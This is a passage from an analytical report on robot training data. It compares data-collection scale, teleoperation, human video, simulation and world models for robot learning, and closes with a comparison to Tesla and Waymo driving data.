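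The much larger figures come from companies, and outsiders have not checked them. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes package-sorting machines. In *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), he says the machines have collected 200,000 hours of data while sorting 100 million packages. That is about 22 years of robot work, far more than the one-year collection in his editorial, but all of it comes from one job, repeated about every seven seconds.

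Most of the other large company collections record people instead of robots. In April 2026, when Generalist reported over 500,000 hours, it said it had pretrained both its models without any robot data, using only recordings of people wearing inexpensive devices. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* had reported 270,000 hours of "real-world manipulation trajectories" in November 2025, which readers could easily have taken for robot data. Xiaomi (2026) reports the two kinds separately, with 100,000 hours collected without robots and over 7,200 hours of its own robots working in real homes.

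Yicai's *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了* (2026), a Chinese business report, says that the data company Mifeng has accumulated a million hours of data without using robots. Nearly half of it comes from people working with bare hands while wearing a device on their heads. A LiberAI press release (2026) claims 2.2 million hours of "human experience", which seems to be mostly video from the web.

| Collection | Hours | Who or what did the task | Company claim? | How many times larger 876 million hours is |
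|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | Robots steered by people | No, the data are public | 247,000 |
| Xiaomi, robot recordings | 7,200 | Robots | Yes | 122,000 |
| Xiaomi, pretraining | 100,000 | People | Yes | 8,800 |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | Robots sorting packages | Yes | 4,400 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | People | Yes | 1,800 |
| Mifeng | 1 million | People | Yes | 880 |
| LiberAI | 2.2 million | People, probably mostly in web video | Yes | 400 |

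The gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to a few hundred in little more than a year if recordings of people count, but it has hardly changed if only data from robots doing varied tasks counts.

Collection has also become much faster than Goldberg assumed. Generalist said in November 2025 that it was adding over 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, reaching 876 million hours would take about 1,700 years. The Chinese retailer JD.com wants to collect over 10 million hours in two years, according to Yicai, a pace that would reach 876 million in 175 years. Several companies collecting at once would take less time.

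These totals are a poor measure of how useful the data is. LiberAI reports that a model pretrained on 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves did better on its robot tests than one pretrained on 2 million hours of web video, 200 times as much. Raw robot hours can also overstate how much usable data there is. A manager at a technology company told Yicai that eight hours of teleoperation in a laboratory often yield only one usable hour.

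### What happens when developers add data

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test of how robots' performance changes with the amount of training data. The team collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations. Performance in new environments and with new objects roughly followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects, so each doubling of that number reduced the remaining error by about the same proportion. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same environment or with the same object hardly helped.

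The researchers used this result to plan a new round of collection. Four people spent one afternoon recording two tasks in many different places, and the resulting models succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with unfamiliar objects. This is encouraging for training a robot to do one task in many places. But each model learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show how much data a robot would need to learn thousands.

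Physical Intelligence, an American startup, found a similar benefit from variety in its 2025 report on π0.5, a model for robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved as the company increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104. With all 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Both studies had robots attempt real tasks, but much of the later evidence concerns prediction error, which is the difference between the movements a model outputs and those in recordings it has not seen.

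Generalist fitted this formula to its GEN-0 model:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the model's error in predicting the next action on a given set of tasks, after further training on those tasks. D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Across 16 sets of tasks, more pretraining data led to lower error. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Xiaomi also reports that prediction error falls steadily as data and model size grow.

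Unlike the Chinchilla formula, Generalist's has no constant term for error that no amount of data can remove. That cannot be quite right, because two people fold the same shirt differently, so a model can't predict every movement exactly. The formula may be accurate over the range Generalist tested but unreliable at a billion recorded movements, the amount for which the company uses it to make predictions.

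It is also uncertain how well prediction error tracks success. Allshire and colleagues compared several measures with how well their models performed on real robots. The distance between predicted and recorded movements was a fairly good guide to performance, but the loss on held-out recordings, which is a different quantity for these models, was not. In one case the loss rose during training while the robot kept improving. Generalist and Xiaomi report the distance between predicted and recorded movements, but Allshire and colleagues warn that even this cannot reliably predict success rates.

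Generalist has published some success rates as well. The table shows its results from April 2026 on three tasks.

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot, because pretraining is the main difference between the two versions. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had about twice as much data, but also more computing power, reinforcement learning and new methods for running the model. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

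LiberAI set a harder test, in which its robot attempted 60 tasks without any robot demonstrations of those tasks. It succeeded in 63.5% of trials on pick-and-place tasks, 34% on other kinds of manipulation, and 10.5% on the most difficult group, for an average of 36%. This test is closer to what general-purpose work would demand than Generalist's, in which a robot reached 99% on a simple job it had practiced.

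### Why nobody can say how many hours are enough

Yao Maoqing, Mifeng's chairman, told Yicai that general physical AI will ultimately require tens or hundreds of millions of hours of data. His company sells such data, and the article gives no calculation behind the estimate.

It is difficult to calculate how much data a useful robot would need, because the answer depends on how quickly failures fall as data grows. LiberAI's model failed in 64% of trials after training on 2.2 million hours. Suppose that a useful robot can fail at most 1% of the time and that the failure rate follows a power law. If ten times as much data made failures ten times rarer, the developer would need 64 times as much data, or about 140 million hours. If ten times as much data only halved the failures, the developer would need a million times as much, or 2.2 trillion hours. Both rates of improvement are invented. To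 find the real one, researchers would have to measure success on varied, unfamiliar tasks over a wide range of dataset sizes.

Even a measured rate would hold only for one kind of model. Allshire and colleagues trained several versions of a model on the same 7,000 hours of robot data, changing only how the part that processes images and language connects to the part that produces movements. The versions' average progress on three tasks ranged from 11.7% to 61.4%. A developer using the worst design might have concluded that 7,000 hours was far too little, when much of the problem was the design.

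The mix of data matters too. Generalist says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but in its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets, the prediction errors were within 5% of each other. LiberAI's comparison of glove data with web video is stronger evidence, but LiberAI makes the glove.

### The debate over whether data will solve robotics

In May 2025, six roboticists debated the proposition that "data will solve robotics and automation" at a conference in Atlanta. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents their arguments and appeared in Science Robotics alongside Goldberg's editorial. Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for the proposition. Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for models, here meaning explicit descriptions of physics and the robot's body written by engineers.

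According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus argued that physical models work well in controlled settings but that their assumptions fail elsewhere. No engineer can write equations for every way a shirt might crumple. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of various tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, a behavior that engineers previously had to program by hand.

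Billard replied that real-world data are scarce and that tasks vary endlessly. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025) reports Billard's view that the value lies in data that add something new, so collecting more of the same is wasteful. Lin and colleagues similarly found that extra demonstrations in the same place soon stop helping. Park objected to the cost of collecting data and to relying on systems that handle more than 99% of cases, because the remaining failures could be catastrophic. Kaelbling had a similar worry about systems that work "until they suddenly don't".

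The organizers assigned the sides, and Grassmann notes that all six speakers favored some combination of them. They mostly disagreed about how much knowledge engineers should build in and how much a robot should learn. Correct built-in knowledge reduces the data needed, but Praxis Currents' *The age of empiricism in Physical AI* argues in an addendum to the debate that incorrect knowledge can prevent a robot from finding a better solution. The addendum calls large-scale data necessary for general-purpose robots but leaves open whether that data is sufficient.

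Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually win, but he is concerned about how long that will take. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work, as Ambi and the robotaxi company Waymo do. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* is more confident that data will solve robotics, though it also says "eventually". It predicts that human demonstrations will reach a limit, after which robots will have to improve by practicing on their own.

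All of this makes 876 million hours a poor target. A robot with a good built-in model of its own arm doesn't have to learn from recordings how its joints move, and the editorial's comparison with text can't account for that.

### Whether the missing data are about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several humanoid robots, thinks that most developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, written in autumn 2025, he criticizes Tesla and Figure for planning to teach humanoid robots mainly with video of people using their hands. If he is right, collecting more of this video will not make the robots dexterous.

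He starts from the great successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form suited to human senses, often with technology developed to send sounds, pictures or words between people. People have no comparable, established way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else.

He then gives evidence that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Video of the first attempt would show how her fingers moved but not the slipping and pressure that guided them.

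The experiment supports Brooks less clearly than it seems to. The woman did light the match with numb fingertips, so the task was possible without feeling in them. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with normal touch, while a robot that has only ever had cameras starts with neither.

Part of Brooks's argument about engineered inputs is also out of date. He points to convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. The image models that Allshire and colleagues used are transformers, which have much less of this structure built in and learn it from data. His observation about recording touch does not depend on that example.

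The most direct reply comes from Allshire and colleagues, whose models receive images and joint positions but no touch readings. They report that their robots can put a key into a lockbox and six AirPods into place. Brooks had quoted his colleague Benjie Holson's guess that robots trained from demonstrations were precise to about one to three centimeters, which would be too coarse for a keyhole. The joint positions may give some information about force, because a gripper that stops short of its target has probably met resistance. This information is much cruder than what a fingertip senses, but it may be enough for many jobs.

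Another reply is that developers can record touch. Rus's laboratory measures fingertip pressure while volunteers cook, and Mifeng's recordings include touch and force, according to Yicai. Tedrake, who argued for data in Atlanta, also thinks robots need force and touch sensors, according to MIT CSAIL. Brooks himself describes a promising MIT device that lets a person's hand control a robot hand fitted with touch sensors. So he and the supporters of data agree more than the title of his essay suggests. If touch turns out to be essential, developers will need new sensors as well as more hours of data, and the millions of hours of ordinary video they already have will be less useful for the most delicate work.

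Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Generalist's results on boxes and phones are some evidence against such a long delay, but they cover only a few practiced tasks and don't show that a humanoid could do them profitably. Robots also still struggle with some simple tasks. When Allshire and colleagues asked robots to turn mugs right side up, none of the six model designs they compared succeeded more than 2% of the time. A lack of touch is only one possible explanation, since cameras can show whether a mug is upside down.

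## Ways of collecting physical data, and what simulation can replace

The most useful recordings for training a robot show its own joints, cameras and motors at work, and they are also the most expensive to make. Cheaper methods record a person instead of a robot, or use a software simulation instead of recording either. The robot then has to learn in some other way whatever these methods leave out.

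### Teleoperation

A teleoperation recording contains the robot's camera images, joint positions and motor commands. The robot that learns from it has the same kind of body, so developers do not have to translate human movements into robot movements.

The full cost of an hour of teleoperation data fell from about $340 in early 2024 to $118 in March 2026, according to a Silicon Valley Robotics Center estimate cited by Tech Times. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of even a low-cost station at about $20,000. A manager told Yicai that only one hour in eight is usable. If that is right, and the $118 doesn't already allow for waste, a usable hour costs over $900.

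Operators often work at a distance from the robot and cannot feel what it touches. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, says this slows them down, and a model trained on their recordings learns the same slow pace. Potter adds that such recordings may not be very good for teaching delicate handling. Still, Allshire and colleagues' robots learned from teleoperation to put a key into a lockbox, so skilled operators can make up for some of the lack of touch.

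Recordings from a laboratory tend to look alike. Tech Times relays a report of workers in Shanghai who spent whole weeks in headsets and exoskeletons, making the same movement with a microwave door hundreds of times a day. Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of those repetitions add little.

The Shougang data center in Beijing opened in March 2025 with 100 robots and ten mock settings, including car assembly and retail, and aimed to trade over a million records a year. Yicai reported in September 2026 that the center had stopped operating and that its partner, the robot maker RealMan, had withdrawn. The operator says it is renovating the center and will turn to world models. Yicai warns that similar centers may face the same trouble, partly because changing light and passing people are hard to imitate in a laboratory.

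Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) describes another center, run in Beijing by the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, that has more than 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers. A single closure therefore does not show that such centers can't work. But robot makers complained to Yicai Global that the data they can buy vary in quality, and several have started collecting their own.

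### Gloves and handheld grippers

A handheld gripper is a robot hand that a person holds and operates. The person squeezes a trigger to close its fingers around real objects, while cameras and sensors record its view and movements. The RAI Institute builds its gripper, Koala, in two versions with the same fingers and sensors, one powered by a person's hand and the other by motors. The person can feel the object resist and, after some practice, works at close to normal speed.

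These grippers can also record force. In the institute's example, a mechanic loosening a stuck bolt pushes harder and harder on the wrench before anything moves. Video shows no change during that time, so a robot that learned only from video would put the wrench on the bolt and stop there. Similarly, a hand resting on a bottle cap looks almost the same as a hand squeezing it. These examples support Brooks's argument about touch better than the experiment with the match does, because sharper video would not reveal the difference in force.

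The drawback is that operators lose some dexterity. Koala has only three movements they can control separately, far fewer than a human hand. Even practiced operators found it difficult to turn a screwdriver or hold a nail steady with an earlier gripper that had two simple jaws. A glove leaves the fingers free, but developers have to convert human finger movements into movements the robot's hand can make.

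Collecting data with hand-mounted cameras or handheld grippers doesn't require a robot, so the main cost is labor, and an hour of data still takes about an hour of someone's time. Of Mifeng's million hours, 350,000 come from people with cameras on their hands and nearly 150,000 from people holding grippers. Generalist achieved some of the best results so far after pretraining on recordings from wearable devices. The RAI Institute argues for a method it is developing, and it gives no success rates for Koala.

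### First-person video

Egocentric video needs only a camera on someone's head. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, a CNN report by Yang, describes Micro1, a company whose roughly 4,000 contractors in 71 countries film themselves cooking, cleaning and gardening. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. This kind of work pays $5 to $20 an hour. Egocentric-100K, a public collection filmed by 14,228 factory workers, has about 100,000 hours of video, 28 times as many hours as the largest open collection of teleoperation recordings.

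The video contains no joint angles, motor commands or forces. Developers therefore use software to estimate how the camera moved and where the wrist and finger joints were in each frame. They then calculate similar movements for a robot's hand and train the model to predict them. The estimates contain errors, especially when the hand hides a small object it is holding.

Much of the footage is also unusable. The founder of Objectways, a company that collects and labels such video, told Yang that only about half of what people submit is usable. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with about 18,000 hours of raw video and kept roughly 1,850 after cutting it into complete actions and discarding clips with bad images or tracking.

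### How much robots learn from human video

*HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarizes several experiments in which adding human video helped. In one, called EgoMimic, a robot trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, while a robot trained on three hours of robot data scored 74. People work faster, producing 1,400 demonstrations an hour compared with the robot's 135.

Later work by Kareer and colleagues (2026), also cited in *HubEgo-100K*, suggests that human video helps a model only after it has been pretrained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. After such pretraining, adding human video nearly doubled performance in settings that the model had seen only in that video, in one case raising it from 32% to 71%.

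In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested whether pretraining on video of people helps robots use hands with 22 movable joints. They pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of this video, then trained it on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. Finally, they trained it on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The tests included sorting cards, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. They report that average success was 54% higher than without pretraining. In a separate test without the matched recordings, the robots did better with each increase in pretraining video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

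Human video greatly reduced the need for robot data but did not eliminate it. In a test with only one robot demonstration of shirt folding, the robot succeeded up to 88% of the time, though the matched recordings had already included folding.

Ma and colleagues asked whether human video is better than robot data for pretraining. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The model pretrained on human video had about 20% lower prediction error on tasks the demonstrations did not cover, but only about 6% lower on tasks they did cover.

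That result is important, but the paper's abstract makes it sound stronger than it is. According to the abstract, human video raised success on real robots by 52.5 percentage points with familiar objects and 90 points with new ones, but these figures are relative to no pretraining on human or robot data. Ma and colleagues give no real-robot success rates for the model pretrained on robot data, and prediction error is an uncertain guide to success. Matching the two sources by hours also favors human video, because 100 hours of it contained about 45,000 recorded movements, compared with about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. Still, getting more movements per hour is a real advantage for a developer with a fixed budget.

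Yuan and colleagues show the limits more clearly. They tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as movements. For both, they kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. With more video, both models became better at predicting where the wrist should go, with the error falling by about a fifth on recordings from a real two-handed robot. But predictions of how the wrist should turn and where the fingertips should be did not consistently improve.

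Yuan and colleagues suspect that small tracking errors hide fine finger movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other model. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the gains are 13 or 14 more successes, and either could be due to chance.

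These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, who had about eleven times as much video. Zheng's robots could also have learned much of the finger movement from the robot demonstrations. If so, human video teaches a robot what to reach for and roughly how to move, but the robot still needs some robot data for the last few millimeters. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) mentions a model, Dyna-2, that extended pretraining to a million hours of human video and improved on robot tasks, so the benefit may continue well beyond Nvidia's 20,000 hours.

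Human video might be enough to teach a robot to move around a building. Tech Times reports that the robot company Figure claims to have trained a humanoid to walk to places such as the fridge using only video of people in homes. But walking to a fridge requires much less precise contact than taking out an egg.

### Filming in private homes

In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean any New York City apartment for free. The cleaners wore caps with cameras under the brims, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robot developers, according to Understanding AI. The delivery company DoorDash pays couriers through an app called Tasks to film themselves washing dishes, folding clothes and making beds.

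Such video shows the inside of people's homes, their possessions and their routines. DoorDash's app also records couriers' voices. Tech Times says the company has not published its consent policy, how long it keeps the video, or what rights couriers retain. Some of the companies that use the footage are unnamed, so couriers cannot know who will end up with it. Children and visitors who are filmed probably have not agreed to it, though the person wearing the camera may have.

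DoorDash does not offer the app in California, Colorado, New York City or Seattle. Tech Times interprets this as a preference for places where workers have fewer protections, although DoorDash might have other reasons. Privacy law can also determine which homes robots learn from. The location of those homes matters because kitchens and even brooms differ between countries, and some Objectways customers pay extra for video from American homes, where they expect to sell robots first.

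Blurring faces would help, but the layout of a home and the objects in it can still identify someone. A developer could avoid part of the problem by filming in empty apartments, although the footage would lack the clutter and interruptions that make real homes useful for training.

### Internet video

Developers don't have to pay to film internet video, and there is far more of it. The HumanNet collection contains a million hours, of which over 800,000 are first-person. Ma and colleagues took their 5,000 hours from it, so their result also shows that web video can help train robots if developers choose and label it carefully.

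Most video on the web was not made for training robots. The camera may face the speaker instead of the hands, and cuts can remove the moment when someone picks up a tool. The LAPA method avoids tracking hands by learning a code for the change from one frame to the next, then using robot data to learn which movements correspond to each code. *HubEgo-100K* reports that LAPA trained on human video did better than a model pretrained on a well-known set of robot recordings.

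LiberAI's glove recordings, however, outperformed a set of web video 200 times as large. The company makes the glove and so has an interest in the result, but the difference is hard to dismiss. Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the data company Labellerr AI, expects paid filming to dominate for about three years. After that, he told Yang, software that converts YouTube videos into first-person video could replace it.

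### Why walking transfers from simulation

In a simulator, a program calculates how a virtual robot and its surroundings move. It records everything, including forces, and many copies of the robot can practice at once. Understanding AI describes how Figure taught its humanoid to walk in simulation. A virtual copy of the robot tried to walk millions of times, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever worked. The company says it got years of practice in a few hours, and the resulting model could make the physical robot walk too. Nearly every humanoid maker now does something similar.

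Simulation works well for walking. Engineers know the weight, shape and motor strength of their robot, and it mostly touches the world with its feet. They don't know what ground it will walk on, so they simulate thousands of terrains, and a robot that can handle all of them can usually handle a real floor. A program can also score walking easily by measuring how far the robot got before it fell. Even bad attempts differ in distance, so reinforcement learning has a useful signal from the start.

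Handling objects is harder in all these respects. Whether a glass slips depends on its friction, its weight and exactly where the fingers touch it, and a small error can make the robot drop it. Cloth and food change shape in ways that are hard to calculate. Developers can vary the friction or weight in a simulator to prepare a robot for surprises, but this works only if the simulator can represent the effect. The result is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of skill when a robot trained in simulation operates in the real world.

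A robot may also have nothing to learn from if a task is so hard that it never succeeds. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. When the only reward was for driving the nail all the way in, the hand never succeeded and so never improved. With extra rewards for progress, which the researchers had to design carefully, it took 50 hours of simulated practice to reach a 90% success rate. With 25 demonstrations from a person in virtual reality and no extra rewards, it took about six hours.

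Copying the demonstrations was not enough either. A hand that had only copied them could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail, and it needed practice to learn the rest. The hand that learned without demonstrations also held the hammer awkwardly. Understanding AI partly attributes this to imperfect simulation of friction, whereas Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of expressing good technique as a set of rewards. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it did not test whether the skill would transfer to a physical hand. It still showed that demonstrations help, which is one reason developers want recordings of people even if they plan to use reinforcement learning later.

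### The Ai2 experiment

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes MolmoBot, a robot model that learned to handle real objects without any real robot data. Its makers generated 5,704 hours of simulated recordings in 94,200 environments.

The simulated robots followed a script instead of learning by trial and error. A program with access to every object's position chose a grasp from a stored list, planned a path for the arm and tried it. If the robot dropped the object, it tried again, and the program saved only recordings that ended in success. The team also varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. The model then learned to imitate these recordings from camera images, much as it would with teleoperation data.

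Ai2 estimates that each hour of data cost $2 to $5 in rented computing, so the whole set would have cost between $11,000 and $29,000. The same number of hours of teleoperation would cost about $670,000, at $118 an hour. Producing the data took less than three days on 100 graphics processors.

MolmoBot then had to move objects such as mugs and bananas onto or into other objects in four real rooms. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

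The comparison does not show that simulated data are twice as good. Ai2 also trained an older Physical Intelligence design, π0, on its simulated data alone, and that version succeeded in 46.5% of trials. The model that reached 79.2% had a different design. The original π0, which has the same design as Ai2's version but was trained on real data, did much worse in the same test, so the simulated data did help.

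MolmoBot did less well at opening doors. A version specialized for the task opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. In nine real-world trials, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults interfered with these trials and the sample is small, but the drop looks like the usual sim-to-real gap.

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Understanding AI that the team was betting on diversity in simulation to overcome that gap. The project's tests only partly support this. When the robot learned to pick up objects, more demonstrations helped. More kinds of objects helped in simulation but soon stopped helping in the real world, and more environments had little effect in either. Lin and colleagues, however, had found that the number of environments mattered a great deal for robots that learned from real recordings. Ai2 suggests that MolmoBot's image model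 had already seen enough variety in ordinary pictures, and that even the smallest number of environments it tested may have been too large to reveal the effect.

*MolmoB0T* limits its method to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because simulators handle these accurately enough. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Understanding AI, listed open problems that included fitting a peg into a hole and working with cloth, rope, food and liquids. Someone also has to write a script for each task, which is difficult for tasks like folding a crumpled shirt that, unlike picking up a banana, don't break down into a few fixed steps. Ai2 itself proposes using simulation for the easy tasks so that developers can spend their money on real recordings of the others.

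Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics startup Skild, is more hopeful about simulation. He expects that a model trained on enough simulated environments and robot bodies will learn to adapt to real situations in general. Skild has trained a four-legged robot that kept walking after engineers sawed its legs in half. But that demonstration covered only walking, and most experts Understanding AI interviewed do not share his optimism.

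### Video from world models

A world model learns from video how cloth folds, without needing equations, so it might supply data that a physics simulator cannot. A developer could have the model generate videos of a task and train a robot on them, or let a virtual robot practice inside the model. Each new scene would require only computing power.

Generated video can look realistic but get the physics wrong. A model trained mostly on videos of people picking up glasses successfully may show a robot succeeding with a grip that would fail in reality. Like synthetic text, generated video needs an outside check, in this case tests on real robots. It also lacks touch data unless developers train the model on touch as well.

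World models are still largely unproven as a source of robot data. There is better evidence for using a video model as a starting point. Ma and colleagues' robots began with a model that generates video, as did one of the two kinds in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. When Yuan and colleagues replaced that model with a smaller, less capable one, adding human video helped the robot much less. Good video models therefore seem to contain knowledge about movement that robots can use, even if the robots aren't trained on the videos those models generate.

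### Robots at work

A robot doing paid work for a customer records all the data that teleoperation would, in a real setting, and the customer covers much of the cost. It also records its own mistakes, which are mostly missing from demonstrations by skilled people. Ambi's package-sorting robots already collect data this way.

Pathak describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. Robots have to do some useful work before anyone will deploy them, and making them useful probably takes a lot of data. The first company to find another large source of data could therefore gain a growing advantage, since better robots would be used for more jobs and produce more recordings.

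Customers expect robots to be highly reliable. Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that humanoids in controlled settings such as factories complete their tasks 99.9% of the time, while robots fold T-shirts successfully only about 70% or 80% of the time.

One solution is to begin with jobs where partial success is useful. Xi Yue, co-founder of the Chinese company Robotera, told Yicai Global that a robot should reach "70 out of 100" before deployment and then improve on the job. Robotera's parcel-handling robots were fairly inaccurate on their first day and needed several months to get much better. Xi expects later robots in similar jobs to need only weeks. Starting with conventional engineering, as Goldberg proposes, can also get a robot to 70. So can pretraining on human video or simulation, which doesn't limit the robot to jobs an engineer can program.

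### How long it would take to collect 876 million hours

Goldberg's 876 million hours of reading is a poor target for robots, but it is useful for comparing how fast different sources produce data.

| Source | Hours a year | Years to reach 876 million |
|---|---|---|
| Micro1's contractors, at 160,000 hours a month | 1.9 million | 456 |
| 6,000 robots, each with one usable hour of teleoperation a day | 2.2 million | 400 |
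| 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 73 million | 12 |
| 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 730 million | 1.2 |

The second row is a guess at what Chinese data centers could produce. Yang reports plans for at least 60 centers, which would have 6,000 robots if each were the size of Shougang's. If those robots could work by themselves for 20 hours a day, they would reach the target in 20 years instead of 400. Most of the difference comes from the number of useful hours each robot produces, which is low when the robot needs an operator.

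Even the smaller working fleet, with 10,000 robots, would be very large by current standards. The Beijing Humanoid center has 150. According to an analyst Yang interviewed, most of the humanoids that Chinese companies have mass-produced so far went to training and research, so they are not yet doing the paid work that the last two rows are based on.

Filming people could go much faster than Micro1's current pace. If each of DoorDash's 8 million American couriers filmed chores for 110 hours, they would produce 880 million hours of video. At $5 to $20 an hour, wages for 876 million hours would total $4 billion to $18 billion, or twice that if half the video is unusable. The same number of hours would cost about $103 billion by teleoperation, at $118 an hour, and $2 billion to $4 billion by simulation, at Ai2's prices, though nearly all the simulated hours would repeat the few tasks that someone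 can script.

Investors put over $6 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, according to Tech Times, so the industry could probably afford human video on this scale within a few years if it expected the video to work. An executive at Micro1, which sells such video, told Yang that robots will need "billions of hours" for household chores alone. Nobody has shown that adding video keeps helping up to that amount. Yuan and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that more video by itself would teach robots to use their fingers.

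How quickly working robots can collect useful data depends as much on what they do as on how many there are. A hundred thousand parcel sorters would record 876 million hours in little more than a year, but the recordings would contain almost nothing about cooking or making a bed. A smaller fleet spread across homes, hospitals and workshops would take longer but could collect more useful data for training a general-purpose robot. However, mistakes are also most dangerous in those places, and the people nearby have the strongest reasons to object to a camera.

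## Data that must be measured: driving, weather, biology and laboratories

Robots at work record things that nobody has written down, and other fields also depend on new observations. Reasoning can work out what follows from existing records, but if those records fit two different states of the world equally well, it cannot determine which one is real. A forecaster who understood physics perfectly and had read every book ever written would still need new observations to know where the clouds are this morning.

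### Driving

Tesla has collected more data on a physical skill than any robot company described in the last two sections. Its cars carry cameras and can run Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives while the owner watches the road. 聯合新聞網's *特斯拉達成自駕重大里程碑 FSD全球累計里程達100億英里* reports that customers passed 10 billion miles with it in spring 2026, including about 3.76 billion in cities. At an average of 40 miles an hour, the total comes to 250 million hours, over a quarter of Goldberg's 876 million. By late April, the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, according to Agent009's *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving*.

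Tesla's customers pay for most of this. They buy the cars, and Mundo Now's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to the system. If every subscriber paid the American price of $99 a month, the subscriptions would bring in about $2 billion a year.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has only about 4,000 cars. They combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo uses human drivers to map a city before it offers rides there. It also tests its software in simulation, where engineers can replay a dangerous moment and change the details. Investors and lenders are funding Waymo's expansion, with $5 billion coming from recent debt financing, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

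By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Tesla's customers drive that far in under ten days. But Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 2 million miles without a supervisor by the end of September, eight times as many as at the end of June, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct*. Waymo therefore had about a thousand times as many driverless miles as Tesla at the end of June.

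Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". Tesla's customers have since driven that far with its Full Self-Driving system and still have to watch the road. Teslarati's *Tesla announces crazy new Full Self-Driving milestone* points out that miles driven on the system are different from training data, so this does not quite refute Musk, but the difference makes his threshold hard to check.

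The safety figures are also easy to misread, because a crash rate depends heavily on which crashes it counts.

| Fleet | What the rate counts | Crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes in an insurers' study | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Waymo, six months | Any contact reported to the federal regulator | About 8 | No comparable figure |
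| Tesla, July to November 2025 | Crashes reported to the federal regulator | About 18 | No comparable figure |

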